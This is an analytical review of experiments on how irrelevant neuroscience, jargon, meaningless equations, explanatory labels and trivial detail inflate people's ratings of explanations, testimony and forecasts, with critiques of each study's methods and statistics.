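Neuroscience raised ratings more than any other kind of padding, and it helped good explanations as much as circular ones. The latter result differs from the 2008 finding, which supports the suspicion that the original sentence structure had helped to hide the circularity. Students who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were usually better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but they were no less swayed by neuroscience.

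Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins objected to this kind of control. Readers may find a sentence about industrialisation irrelevant and lower their ratings, which would exaggerate the effect of neuroscience and understate that of length. They therefore also shortened the neuroscience versions and kept their own padding to psychology. Still, the two methods produced similar estimates of the effect of length, 0.18 points for a social science sentence and 0.22 for psychological padding. The first figure is not statistically significant, but because the two are close, around 0.2 points is a reasonable guess for short explanations like these.

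As a second check, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked 39 other students whether each added sentence, shown by itself, could come from a textbook or academic publication. The hard science sentences averaged 5.03 out of 7, the neuroscience ones 4.57 and the social science ones 4.36. Sounding more scholarly therefore did not explain the advantage of the neuroscience sentences, which appeared only when they stood next to a question about the mind. The researchers concluded that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind and so privilege it when explaining behaviour. As they acknowledged, though, relevance to the question is arguably part of an argument's quality. For example, a sentence about which part of the brain is active during mental rotation is at least relevant to a question about mental rotation.

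In *Explaining the alluring influence of neuroscience information on scientific reasoning*, Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) found that neuroscience information gave readers a stronger feeling of understanding. Length cannot account for this, because the comparison article was equally long. The researchers also took into account how well people reasoned about science and what they already believed about the article's claim.

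### A preference for more basic science

Information about the brain may make explanations of psychology more appealing because neuroscience studies a more basic level than psychology, as the reductive allure effect would predict. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested for that effect across the sciences in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They ranked six fields from least to most fundamental, in the order social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. For each of 24 phenomena they wrote good and bad explanations, each in a plain version and a *reductive* version, which included irrelevant information from the next more fundamental field. Since physics was last in the order, its reductive versions referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The versions for any one phenomenon differed in length by at most four words.

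The 259 participants included in the analysis rated the reductive explanations 1.26 on average and the others 1.04. This gap of 0.22 is much smaller than the gap between good explanations (1.76) and bad ones (0.53). The reductive information had a clearly significant effect by itself only in psychology. In physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, the effect was in the same direction but only marginally significant. In social science it was reversed, with explanations averaging 0.90 with added psychology and 1.13 without it.

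That reversal is hard to explain by a general preference for reduction, since psychology is the more basic of the two fields. The team suggested that people dislike explanations at the level of individual people, perhaps because they don't regard psychology as much of a science. Participants did rate psychology as less rigorous and prestigious than the natural sciences. But prestige can't be the full explanation either, because in the experiments of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, genetics and physics raised the ratings of psychological explanations much less than neuroscience did.

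The two sets of results fit together better if people want an explanation to draw on the science one level below the phenomenon, not several levels below. Genes and particles are a long way below mental rotation. Weisberg and colleagues found some support for this preference in their 2018 paper, in which 82 people chose the methods that would help scientists investigate various phenomena. People mostly chose methods from the phenomenon's own field or the field just below it.

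The materials had weaknesses too. One question was why male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob them more when other males are around. The good explanation is that they are defending territory and that the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one says only that they are seeking mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The researchers made both reductive by adding the same sentence about aggressive behaviour and testosterone. This adds little to the good explanation, but it is the first mention of aggression in the bad one, so it hints at the correct answer. Experts had confirmed that the additions explained nothing, but Weisberg and colleagues conceded in 2018 that such additions might have improved the explanations in some way.

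The three failed replications by Wilson and colleagues raise a larger doubt about whether the effect is as strong as reported. The preference for reductive explanations plausibly explains the neuroscience results, but the evidence that it extends to other sciences is weak.

### Why length might count at all

None of this explains why anyone should like a padded explanation. Papers in this field often refer to a general preference for longer explanations, but some of the evidence they cite is indirect. Hopkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in which someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, and 93% agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies". That reason is empty, since everyone in the queue has to make copies. But the experiment measured whether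 people would agree to a small favour, not whether they found an explanation satisfying, and the empty reason made no difference when the person had 20 pages.

A theory of persuasion from the same period can explain both halves of this result. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguish two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to assess what they read. Someone who cares a lot but lacks the knowledge may still have to rely on cues.

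Petty and Cacioppo tested the effect of the number of arguments in 1984. Undergraduates read a message in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. It contained three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that the university would earn the highest rating from a national accrediting board. One weak argument likened examining only graduate students to racial discrimination. Some participants learned that the exam might begin the next year and so affect them, and others that it might begin in ten years.

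*論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), a Japanese summary of the experiment, reports that the students with nothing at stake responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality. Those who might have to take the exam responded to quality but, on the whole, not to number, because extra arguments helped when they were strong and backfired when they were weak. The uninvolved students seem to have used a rule of thumb that Petty and Cacioppo called "the more arguments, the better" (quoted in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*, 2025).

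Nine arguments contain more information than three, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer by keeping the number of arguments at three and changing only how many words they took. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones 71 to 83. Students in a pretest had rated the two versions about equally strong and easy to understand.

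The message argued against preserving the environment, which most of the 120 participants favoured. A week or two earlier, Wood and colleagues had given them two minutes to list facts about the subject and two more to list relevant things they had done. They used the total to measure how much each person could draw on to evaluate the arguments. The table shows how much further the long or strong versions moved people's opinions towards the message, on a 15-point scale. The figures are averages of the paper's group means.

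| Facts and actions listed | Long over short arguments | Strong over weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 to 6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| More than 6 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Longer wording was more persuasive only to the people who knew least, and stronger arguments were significantly more persuasive only to the people who knew most. The theory predicts this pattern, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the table. Length had a significant effect among the least knowledgeable, but the difference in that effect between the three groups was not significant (p < .17).

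Participants considered the speaker more expert when his arguments were long. They gave long and short messages similar ratings for validity, a measure that combined how strong, convincing, fair and well thought out the messages seemed, so length did not work by making the arguments look better. Even the least knowledgeable participants rated the strong messages as far more valid than the weak ones, but the strong messages did not persuade them more. A reader who can't assess an explanation might also consider its writer more expert when it is long.

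Other experiments on the number of arguments had mixed results. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), it was the involved readers who changed their minds more after six arguments than after two. This need not contradict the theory, because a careful reader who gets more good arguments has more reason to be persuaded. A later experiment, described in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, is harder to reconcile with the theory. It compared three and nine arguments of moderate quality, and the involved students could vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant main effect on anything the researchers measured.

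Readers of explanations of psychological findings mostly meet the conditions for relying on length. Those in the 2015 studies had little at stake (the Mechanical Turk workers among them earned 20 cents), and few knew the research. But the theory is about changes of opinion, and ratings of satisfaction may work differently.

### The assumption that everything is relevant

Another possible reason comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which includes saying what is relevant and not much more. If someone explains the curse of knowledge and brings up the frontal lobes, a cooperative listener will assume that the frontal lobes matter and look for a connection. On this account, the readers in these experiments reasonably trusted the writer to follow the ordinary rules, which the researchers had deliberately broken. Cruz and Lombrozo similarly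 conclude that laypeople assume jargon fills gaps in an explanation.

The attentional blink explanations offer some support. Their neuroscience was in a separate sentence with no stated link to the rest, and it had little effect in either the first or the third of the 2015 studies. Several readers complained that the explanation didn't show how the frontal lobes related to the finding, so they had apparently looked for a connection.

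But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues put all of their neuroscience in separate sentences and still found an effect. They had also told participants beforehand that some explanations would be better than others, which should have made people less willing to assume that every sentence was relevant. That assumption should also apply equally to a sentence about industrialisation and one about the brain, so to explain why neuroscience did better, one must add that readers can more easily imagine how the brain would matter. The conversational account is therefore most useful for explaining why readers don't ignore padding, but it doesn't by itself explain which padding they will like.

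### Fewer causes or more

A preference for longer explanations also seems to clash with the old idea that simple explanations are better. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo had people diagnose aliens with two symptoms, which could be caused by a single disease or by two separate ones. Without information about how common the diseases were, people strongly preferred the single disease. Even with that information, they still needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour two diseases, so they sometimes chose the single disease when two were more likely.

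Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) found the opposite with more natural material. They collected explanations from sources such as "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to hard questions. Readers preferred explanations that named more causes. The researchers suggested that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

These results are compatible. In the alien example, one disease already explains everything, so a second adds an assumption without explaining anything more. A single cause rarely explains all of a war or a financial crisis, so each further cause can explain something the others don't. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* makes the related proposal that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains.

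However, both experiments counted causes, and an explanation can become longer without naming another cause. The psychological padding in the first 2015 study was meant to add length without adding causes, and readers still rated the longer versions higher. Neuroscience may be different, because a brain area can look like an additional cause. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins noticed that the effect seemed stronger where the text gave the brain a causal role, as when the parietal lobe "governed the babies' expectations". If readers do treat brain areas as additional causes, some of their apparent fascination with the brain may be a general preference for more causes. Testing this would require varying the number of words and the number of apparent causes separately, which none of the neuroscience experiments described here did.

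## Meaningless equations and scientific jargon

An equation with undefined symbols or a term like "acidogenesis" gives most readers no hint of what it refers to, unlike the name of a brain area. Experiments have found that adding such material sometimes raises readers' ratings of a text, even though they could not have understood it, and sometimes lowers the ratings or has no effect.

### An equation from the wrong paper

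Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science in mid-career, suspected that researchers there sometimes used mathematics to make a paper look more impressive. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether this works by paying 200 American adults on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. All said they had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's.

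Both abstracts came from well-cited papers. One was about food sharing among the Meriam, who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. For each participant, Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave its equation. It came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

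Participants rated each abstract from 0 to 100. For each participant, Eriksson subtracted the rating of the abstract without the equation from the rating of the one with it. Each abstract had the equation for half of the participants, so any difference in quality between the two abstracts cancels out in the average. The confidence intervals below were calculated from the standard deviations in the paper.

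| Field of degree | Number of people | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation raised ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations overall. The standard deviation here is that of the differences between each person's two ratings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a Hedges' g from two separate groups. The equation influenced people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100.

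Eriksson's study cannot show that mathematical training protects people from the effect, because participants had chosen their own fields of study. People who choose physics over history differ in many other ways, and Eriksson acknowledged that something other than training could be responsible. The scientists and mathematicians also did not clearly mark the abstract down for containing nonsense, whereas the neuroscience experts in the 2008 study had marked down good explanations that contained irrelevant neuroscience.

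A more basic problem is that the experiment had no control sentence. The added sentence made the abstract longer and said that the researchers had developed a model, which a trusting reader could take as extra work that deserved credit. A replication should compare it with a sentence of the same length that reports the model in plain words and omits the equation. The original experiment shows that an irrelevant technical sentence can impress educated readers, but not that the equation caused the effect.

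### When difficult words backfire

Many students seem to believe that difficult language makes a good impression. Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that this doesn't work.

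In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students read part of an application essay for graduate study in English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest synonym in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original essays averaged 0.67, those with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

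Words taken from a thesaurus often don't quite fit, so the complex essays may really have been worse. Oppenheimer therefore had 39 students each read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation thought its author more intelligent, whether or not they knew that it was Descartes. In a third experiment, with 85 students, Oppenheimer used the thesaurus to replace the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. This raised the author's rated intelligence from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7, although automatic replacement should have made this text clumsier too.

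The statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. It describes the effects in the first two experiments as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistics (F = 2.46 and F = 3.65) correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The third result is right on the 5% threshold. Three results in the same direction are better evidence than any one alone, but they leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

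Oppenheimer's explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. On this account, readers who struggle with a text judge its author less favourably. A hard-to-read font also slightly lowered the author's rated intelligence. But when 27 students read either a clean copy of an essay or one that was faint because the printer was low on toner, those with the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). Perhaps they blamed the printer for the difficulty and overcorrected for it.

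These readers were Stanford students who could work out what the long words meant. Oppenheimer warned that other readers might react differently, and that a specialist might even take plain wording as a sign that the author is an outsider.

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested actual jargon on a broader group of 650 American adults. Everyone read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. One version had ten technical terms per paragraph, and the other used plain words instead. Grabmeier (2020), in *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, quotes the jargon version of the paragraph on robots: "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." The plain version replaces the technical terms with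 "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky."

Readers of the jargon rated the text's ease of processing at 4.57 out of 7, against 5.27 for the plain version, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Half of the participants could see a plain definition by moving the mouse over a term, but offering definitions made no difference to the ratings. Definitions may still be useful, since some readers may never have opened them.

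People often cite this experiment as evidence that jargon reduces understanding and support for new technology. It shows less than that. Bullock and colleagues did not test what readers had understood, only how easy the reading felt. Their result for support is an *indirect effect*, which they calculated by multiplying three links in a chain. Plain language raised the ease rating by 0.70 points. Each extra point of ease went with 0.31 points less resistance to the message, and each point less resistance went with 0.39 points more support:

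$$0.70 \times 0.31 \times 0.39 \approx 0.08$$

A gain of 0.08 points on a seven-point scale is tiny. The researchers randomly assigned the wording, but not how easy or objectionable people found it, so only the first link is experimental. Someone who already liked self-driving cars might well have found the paragraph easier, resisted it less and supported the technology more, whatever its wording. The researchers call the effect large because their statistical model explains 21% of the variation in support, but most of that comes from the link between resistance and support, which has little to do with jargon.

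According to Grabmeier, a second paper on the same 650 people reported that jargon also made them less interested in science and less confident that they were good at it. Its lead author, Hillary Shulman, said that difficult words are "a signal that tells people that they don't belong". Because the participants were the same, the second paper's finding is another outcome of one experiment and not a replication.

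### Adding jargon to circular and complete explanations

Cruz and Lombrozo noticed three differences between experiments in which jargon helped and those in which it hurt. Jargon had helped mostly when researchers added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were. It had hurt when researchers replaced plain words with it in fairly complete texts and asked how comprehensible the texts were. In the first three of nine experiments, with 6,698 participants in all, Cruz and Lombrozo varied all three factors.

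In the candy example, the plain circular explanation only restated that crushing produces visible light. The version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light comes "in the form of electromagnetic waves". Charged leptons are a class of particles that includes electrons, and visible light is always an electromagnetic wave, so a physicist would learn very little from this. The complete explanation said that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges, and that something absorbs the energy and gives it off again as visible light. Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote "minimal" explanations that gave part of this mechanism.

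Each of the three experiments tested one kind of explanation and had about 735 participants. Every participant read about three phenomena, one explained in plain words, one with jargon added and one with jargon in place of plain words. The table shows how much jargon changed ratings on the seven-point scales.

| Kind of explanation | Satisfaction with the plain version | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon swapped in | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon swapped in |
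|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It raised their ratings by 0.68 points, or about 0.37 standard deviations, which was roughly two fifths of the gap between plain circular and plain complete explanations. Readers still preferred even minimal explanations to circular ones with jargon, so jargon was a poor substitute for a mechanism. Replacing plain words with jargon in a complete explanation lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points. This fits the results of Oppenheimer and of Bullock and colleagues, who also replaced plain words in texts that already made sense.

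The earlier finding that technical names for brain areas added nothing to a plain mention of the brain also fits, because the plain mention may already have seemed to supply what was missing. Eriksson's result fits less well, because the abstracts were already complete and adding a meaningless equation still raised their ratings. But readers of even a complete abstract see few of the details that determine the quality of the research, so they still have to guess at a lot.

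At least one of the "circular" explanations, for a claimed link between scented candles and bladder cancer, was not entirely circular. The plain version said that the candles change how bladder cells replicate. The jargon version specified that they change "base excision repair", one of the ways cells mend damaged DNA. That detail is a step towards a mechanism, so a reader who recognised the term, or just the word "repair", had some reason to prefer the jargon version.

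### How an unknown word can fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers notice when a plain circular explanation has something missing. If a circular explanation includes jargon, readers assume that the unknown term supplies the missing part. A complete explanation has no obvious gap, so jargon only makes it harder to read.

To test this, they told 1,014 people that an explanation has "gaps" when it lacks information it needs to be complete, and asked how many or how large the gaps were. Half the participants read circular explanations and half read complete ones, each with and without added jargon. Jargon again raised satisfaction only with the circular explanations, this time by 0.80 points. It also made readers see fewer gaps, especially in the circular explanations.

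Two further experiments used invented words to rule out that readers had learned something from the jargon. In the first, with 509 people, Cruz and Lombrozo rearranged the letters of real terms. In the circular explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, hydrolysis and acidogenesis became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". In the second, 1,012 people judged explanations in fake social media posts. They contained less jargon, and the researchers removed any words that might still mean something, so that "base excision repair" became "bensatonicity".

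Invented jargon also made circular explanations more satisfying. A *mediation analysis* splits such an effect into a part associated with a change in perceived gaps and a remainder. It calculates the first part by multiplying two estimates, as Bullock and colleagues did. In the social media experiment, jargon lowered the gap rating by 0.44 points, and each point lower was associated with 0.65 points more satisfaction, so this part of the effect was 0.44 × 0.65, or about 0.29 points of satisfaction.

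| Jargon in the circular explanations | Gain in satisfaction | Part linked to perceived gaps | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real terms | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Real terms with their letters rearranged | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Invented terms in social media posts | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

(The first column adds up the other two. For real terms this comes out slightly higher than the 0.80 from the main analysis, which used a different statistical model.)

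Dryholysis, unlike charged leptons, does not exist, so no reader can have learned anything from the word. But the gain from rearranged terms was about half the gain from real ones, so part of the effect of real jargon may come from terms that readers partly understand or at least recognise as genuine. The exact ratios mean little, because the experiments had different participants and the social media experiment also differed in format and in how much jargon it used.

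The mediation figures are also weaker evidence for the gap-filling account than they look. Participants rated gaps and satisfaction one right after the other. Someone who likes an explanation for any reason will probably say it has few gaps, and the analysis would produce the same numbers if satisfaction influenced the gap ratings rather than the other way around.

### Labels that explain nothing

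Even a single made-up name can make an explanation more satisfying. In a play by Molière, a medical candidate explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested a modern version of this in *The explanatory effect of a label*. Participants read, for example, that Randy took an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly told him to. Some read that he did it because he tends to imitate others and obey commands. Others read that he did it because he has "Depathapy", which the text defined as the same tendency.

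The name raised satisfaction from 3.40 to 4.40 out of 7, about half a standard deviation, among 160 participants. It also lowered the blame people assigned, from 5.40 to 4.55. In a second experiment, both versions described the tendency as "a condition", and the name still raised satisfaction, from 3.58 to 4.39. In a third, both versions stated that the condition *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer had a significant effect. Giffin and colleagues concluded that people take a name as a sign that an underlying cause exists, so the name adds little once the text states a cause.

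Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment with 314 people in Russia. The name again made the explanation more satisfying and reduced blame. In the original experiment, it also made people more likely to believe that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause, but it did not do so here. If the name works by implying a cause, that belief should have become more common too.

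Aslanov and colleagues suggest instead that a medical-sounding name leads readers to classify the behaviour as a disease and apply what they already know about diseases. In a follow-up, 133 students wrote down what they remembered a week later. Those who had seen the name tended to forget it but used words like "disease" or "kleptomania" in its place. By then the name no longer had a significant effect on satisfaction, but the follow-up was too small to tell whether the effect had faded.

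### Does jargon work by making the writer look expert?

Readers may trust an explanation that uses technical terms because they think its source knows the subject. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this by asking how much expertise the source had. Jargon raised perceived expertise for both circular and complete explanations, though more for circular ones. It raised satisfaction only for circular explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that perceived expertise alone cannot explain the effect on satisfaction.

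That conclusion is sound, but perceived expertise could still account for much of the effect. A reader with a complete explanation can judge whether the mechanism is plausible. A reader with a circular one has little to judge by except the writer's apparent expertise, so the same increase in perceived expertise could matter more. Jargon also lowered the comprehensibility of complete explanations by 0.55 points but that of circular ones by only 0.10, so a constant benefit from looking expert could be cancelled out in complete explanations and remain visible in circular ones.

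In the first three experiments, swapping jargon into a circular explanation reduced comprehensibility by 0.48 points, and adding it to a complete one reduced it by a similar 0.55. Yet satisfaction rose by 0.40 for the circular explanation and fell by 0.08 for the complete one. Comprehensibility can't explain that difference, so the completeness of the explanation must matter in some other way. Jargon may fill gaps, as Cruz and Lombrozo believe, or readers may rely more on apparent expertise when the explanation gives them nothing else to judge.

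The experiments on labels weigh slightly against the idea that perceived expertise fully explains the effect. Giffin and colleagues asked participants whether experts recognised the disorder and whether a professional had diagnosed it. The label did not significantly change either answer, although it clearly made the explanation more satisfying.

### Asking readers to explain

If readers wrongly assume that jargon has filled a gap, making them look for the missing information should lower their ratings. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this in two experiments. In one, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. The question about candles, for example, asked how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanation contained the answer. In the other, 512 people rated circular explanations, explained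 each phenomenon themselves, and then rated the original explanations again.

The paper's coefficients imply the following results for circular explanations:

| Task | Advantage of jargon before | Advantage of jargon after | Change for the jargon version | Change for the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.22 | +0.19 |
| Explaining it oneself | 1.08 | 0.54 | −0.42 | +0.13 |

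Answering the question reduced the advantage of jargon by 0.41 points and explaining the phenomenon oneself reduced it by 0.55, so about half of the advantage remained after either task. Some of the reduction came from higher ratings for the plain circular explanation, although that explanation was no better than before. For the question, these higher ratings accounted for almost half of the reduction. Explaining the phenomenon lowered ratings of the version with jargon about twice as much as answering the question did, though the two tasks were in separate experiments.

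The comparison in the question experiment isn't entirely fair either. People who had read jargon got a question that also contained it, such as one asking how chemicals induce changes "specifically, in base excision repair". Such a question is harder to answer, which might lower ratings whether or not the reader had been relying on the jargon. The self-explanation experiment avoids this problem because everyone explained the same phenomena from the same plain questions. But no group simply rated the explanations twice, so some of the change may come from rating them a second time.

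Trying to explain also changed how readers judged their own abilities. Before writing, they expected other people to rate their explanations about 0.8 points higher if they had read jargon than if they had read a plain version. After writing, the difference was about 0.2 points.

A further 421 people rated a selection of these explanations, which excluded those by participants who had refused to answer or seemed to have copied from elsewhere. Only 22.3% of the explanations written by people who had read jargon contained any themselves. Those scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain versions, while the rest scored only 0.14 points higher, which was not significant. Jargon that a reader repeats may therefore impress the next reader too. But people chose whether to repeat it, and those who did may have known more or written better in other ways.

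Writers underestimated their own explanations whether or not they had read jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make people overestimate them. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correlated the ratings writers expected with the ratings they received. The correlation rose from 0.06 before writing to 0.16 afterwards for people who had read jargon but failed to use it, and from 0.15 to 0.30 for those who had read plain versions. Trying to explain something therefore seems to make people slightly better at judging their own explanations, with or without jargon, but they still predicted their ratings poorly afterwards.

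### Jargon as a sign of knowledge that others have

Cruz and Lombrozo defend readers who treat jargon as a placeholder for expert knowledge, on the grounds that nobody can learn all of science. A reader who does not know what base excision repair is can still infer that specialists have studied it and that one of them could explain it. Hemmatian and Sloman (2018) similarly argued that labels get some of their explanatory value from "their ability to point to knowledge in the community".

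The participants could not tell that the researchers had made up words such as "dryholysis", so their being invented is a poor objection to this argument. Trusting technical terms can be a reasonable policy even if it fails when someone deliberately exploits it.

A better test is whether jargon makes readers expect to explain the phenomenon better themselves. It should not if they treat it as a placeholder for other people's knowledge, but it raised their expectations by about 0.8 points. Some may have reasonably expected to impress others by repeating the term, but more than three quarters of the explanations they wrote contained no jargon. Many readers apparently mistook a reference to other people's knowledge for knowledge of their own. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) quotes Lombrozo's summary of the results, which was that jargon "can support illusions of understanding".

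The defence also predicts that jargon will make people more willing to consult an expert. Cruz and Lombrozo found this in their first three experiments. They also cite earlier work on the *easiness effect*, in which plain texts made readers overconfident in their own judgement. But when Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon, they could not reproduce the expected harms of plain language. Avoiding jargon also made the author seem more honest and well-meaning. Jargon may sometimes encourage useful deference, but not reliably.

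Adults seem to know that an expert can be unclear. In *Jargon Jinx*, McCarthy and Keil asked children and adults to judge teachers who explained how to repair an unfamiliar mechanism. Children aged 6 to 9 did not consider that jargon can be a sign of expertise and still be useless to a beginner. Adults understand this about teachers in general, but many of Cruz and Lombrozo's participants did not apply it when judging whether they could explain something themselves.

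Whether jargon deserves trust depends on its cue validity, or how well it predicts quality, and the evidence is thin and mixed. Oppenheimer cites a study by Pennebaker and King (1999) in which students who used more long words in class assignments also tended to have higher exam grades. Among scientists, the relationship may run the other way. *Jargon in Science*, a news report, describes an analysis of more than 21,000 scientific papers, which found that papers with more jargon in their titles and abstracts got fewer citations. Neither finding is about explanations for lay readers, and citations measure attention as much as quality.

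## Added detail in testimony, forecasts and political chatbots

Detail is the number of specific facts in a text. More detail usually makes a text longer, but "he bought milk and bread" is more detailed than "he bought a few things" and has the same number of words. Detail also differs from jargon, because anyone can understand "milk and bread". Detail can inflate a judgement if people count it in favour of a claim it has no bearing on.

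### Trivial details from an eyewitness

The psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus studied how detailed testimony affects mock jurors in the late 1980s, and described the work in their 1989 paper *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*. In a civil case, the two sides' eyewitnesses contradicted each other. Jurors judged each witness's credibility and each party's share of the negligence partly by which testimony was more detailed. In a robbery and murder case, jurors were more inclined to find the defendant guilty when the prosecution's eyewitness gave more detail. Some reasoned that a witness who remembers trivial details must also remember the culprit better.

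*Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, in Psychology and Society, cites an experiment by Wells and Leippe (1981) in which people who identified the culprit correctly remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who didn't. Perhaps they had concentrated on the face. If this result is typical, jurors should trust an identification slightly less when the witness also gets the trivial details right. Jurors usually can't check such details, though, and know only that the witness supplied them.

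The effect may not be very robust. The same article reports that Bell and Jones (1994) found no significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty in four studies. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier result, because jurors can think a vague witness has a poor memory without thinking the witness is lying. But it suggests that trivial details at most make a witness seem more observant, not more truthful.

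### Forecasts that tell a story

An eyewitness who gives details at least claims to have seen them, but the details in a forecast are guesses, and each one adds another way for the forecast to be wrong.

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is a future with a suspension. Suppose that an invasion has a probability of 1%, and that a suspension has a probability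 of 40% after an invasion and 0.1% otherwise:

$$P(\text{invasion and suspension}) = 0.01 \times 0.40 = 0.0040$$

$$P(\text{suspension}) = 0.0040 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0050$$

Other numbers would change the size of the gap but not its direction. The forecasters' estimates went the other way. They gave the suspension alone an average probability of 0.14%, and the invasion with the suspension 0.47%, more than three times as much. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.) Two similar comparisons, one of them with students, had the same result:

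| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

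The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people commit it because they estimate a story's probability by how coherent it is. An invasion of Poland gives the diplomatic break a cause, so adding it makes the story more coherent but less probable. They point out that a lawyer can make a case more convincing in the same way by guessing at a motive. In one of their experiments, students ranked the possible outcomes of a police investigation into a smuggler, and considered it more likely that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all.

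No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. The experiment also cannot show which group was further from the truth. The detailed version may have reminded people of a route to a suspension that the other group had overlooked. In that case, 0.14% was too low, and the added detail partly corrected the error. But a forecaster who learns from the reminder should raise the estimate for the suspension alone by at least as much.

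The rule also applies only to the story as a whole. Each added detail makes it less likely that the entire account is correct, but relevant details can be good evidence for its main claim. If a witness makes ten independent statements that each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, but the witness may still be right about the culprit.

### Different readings and frequencies

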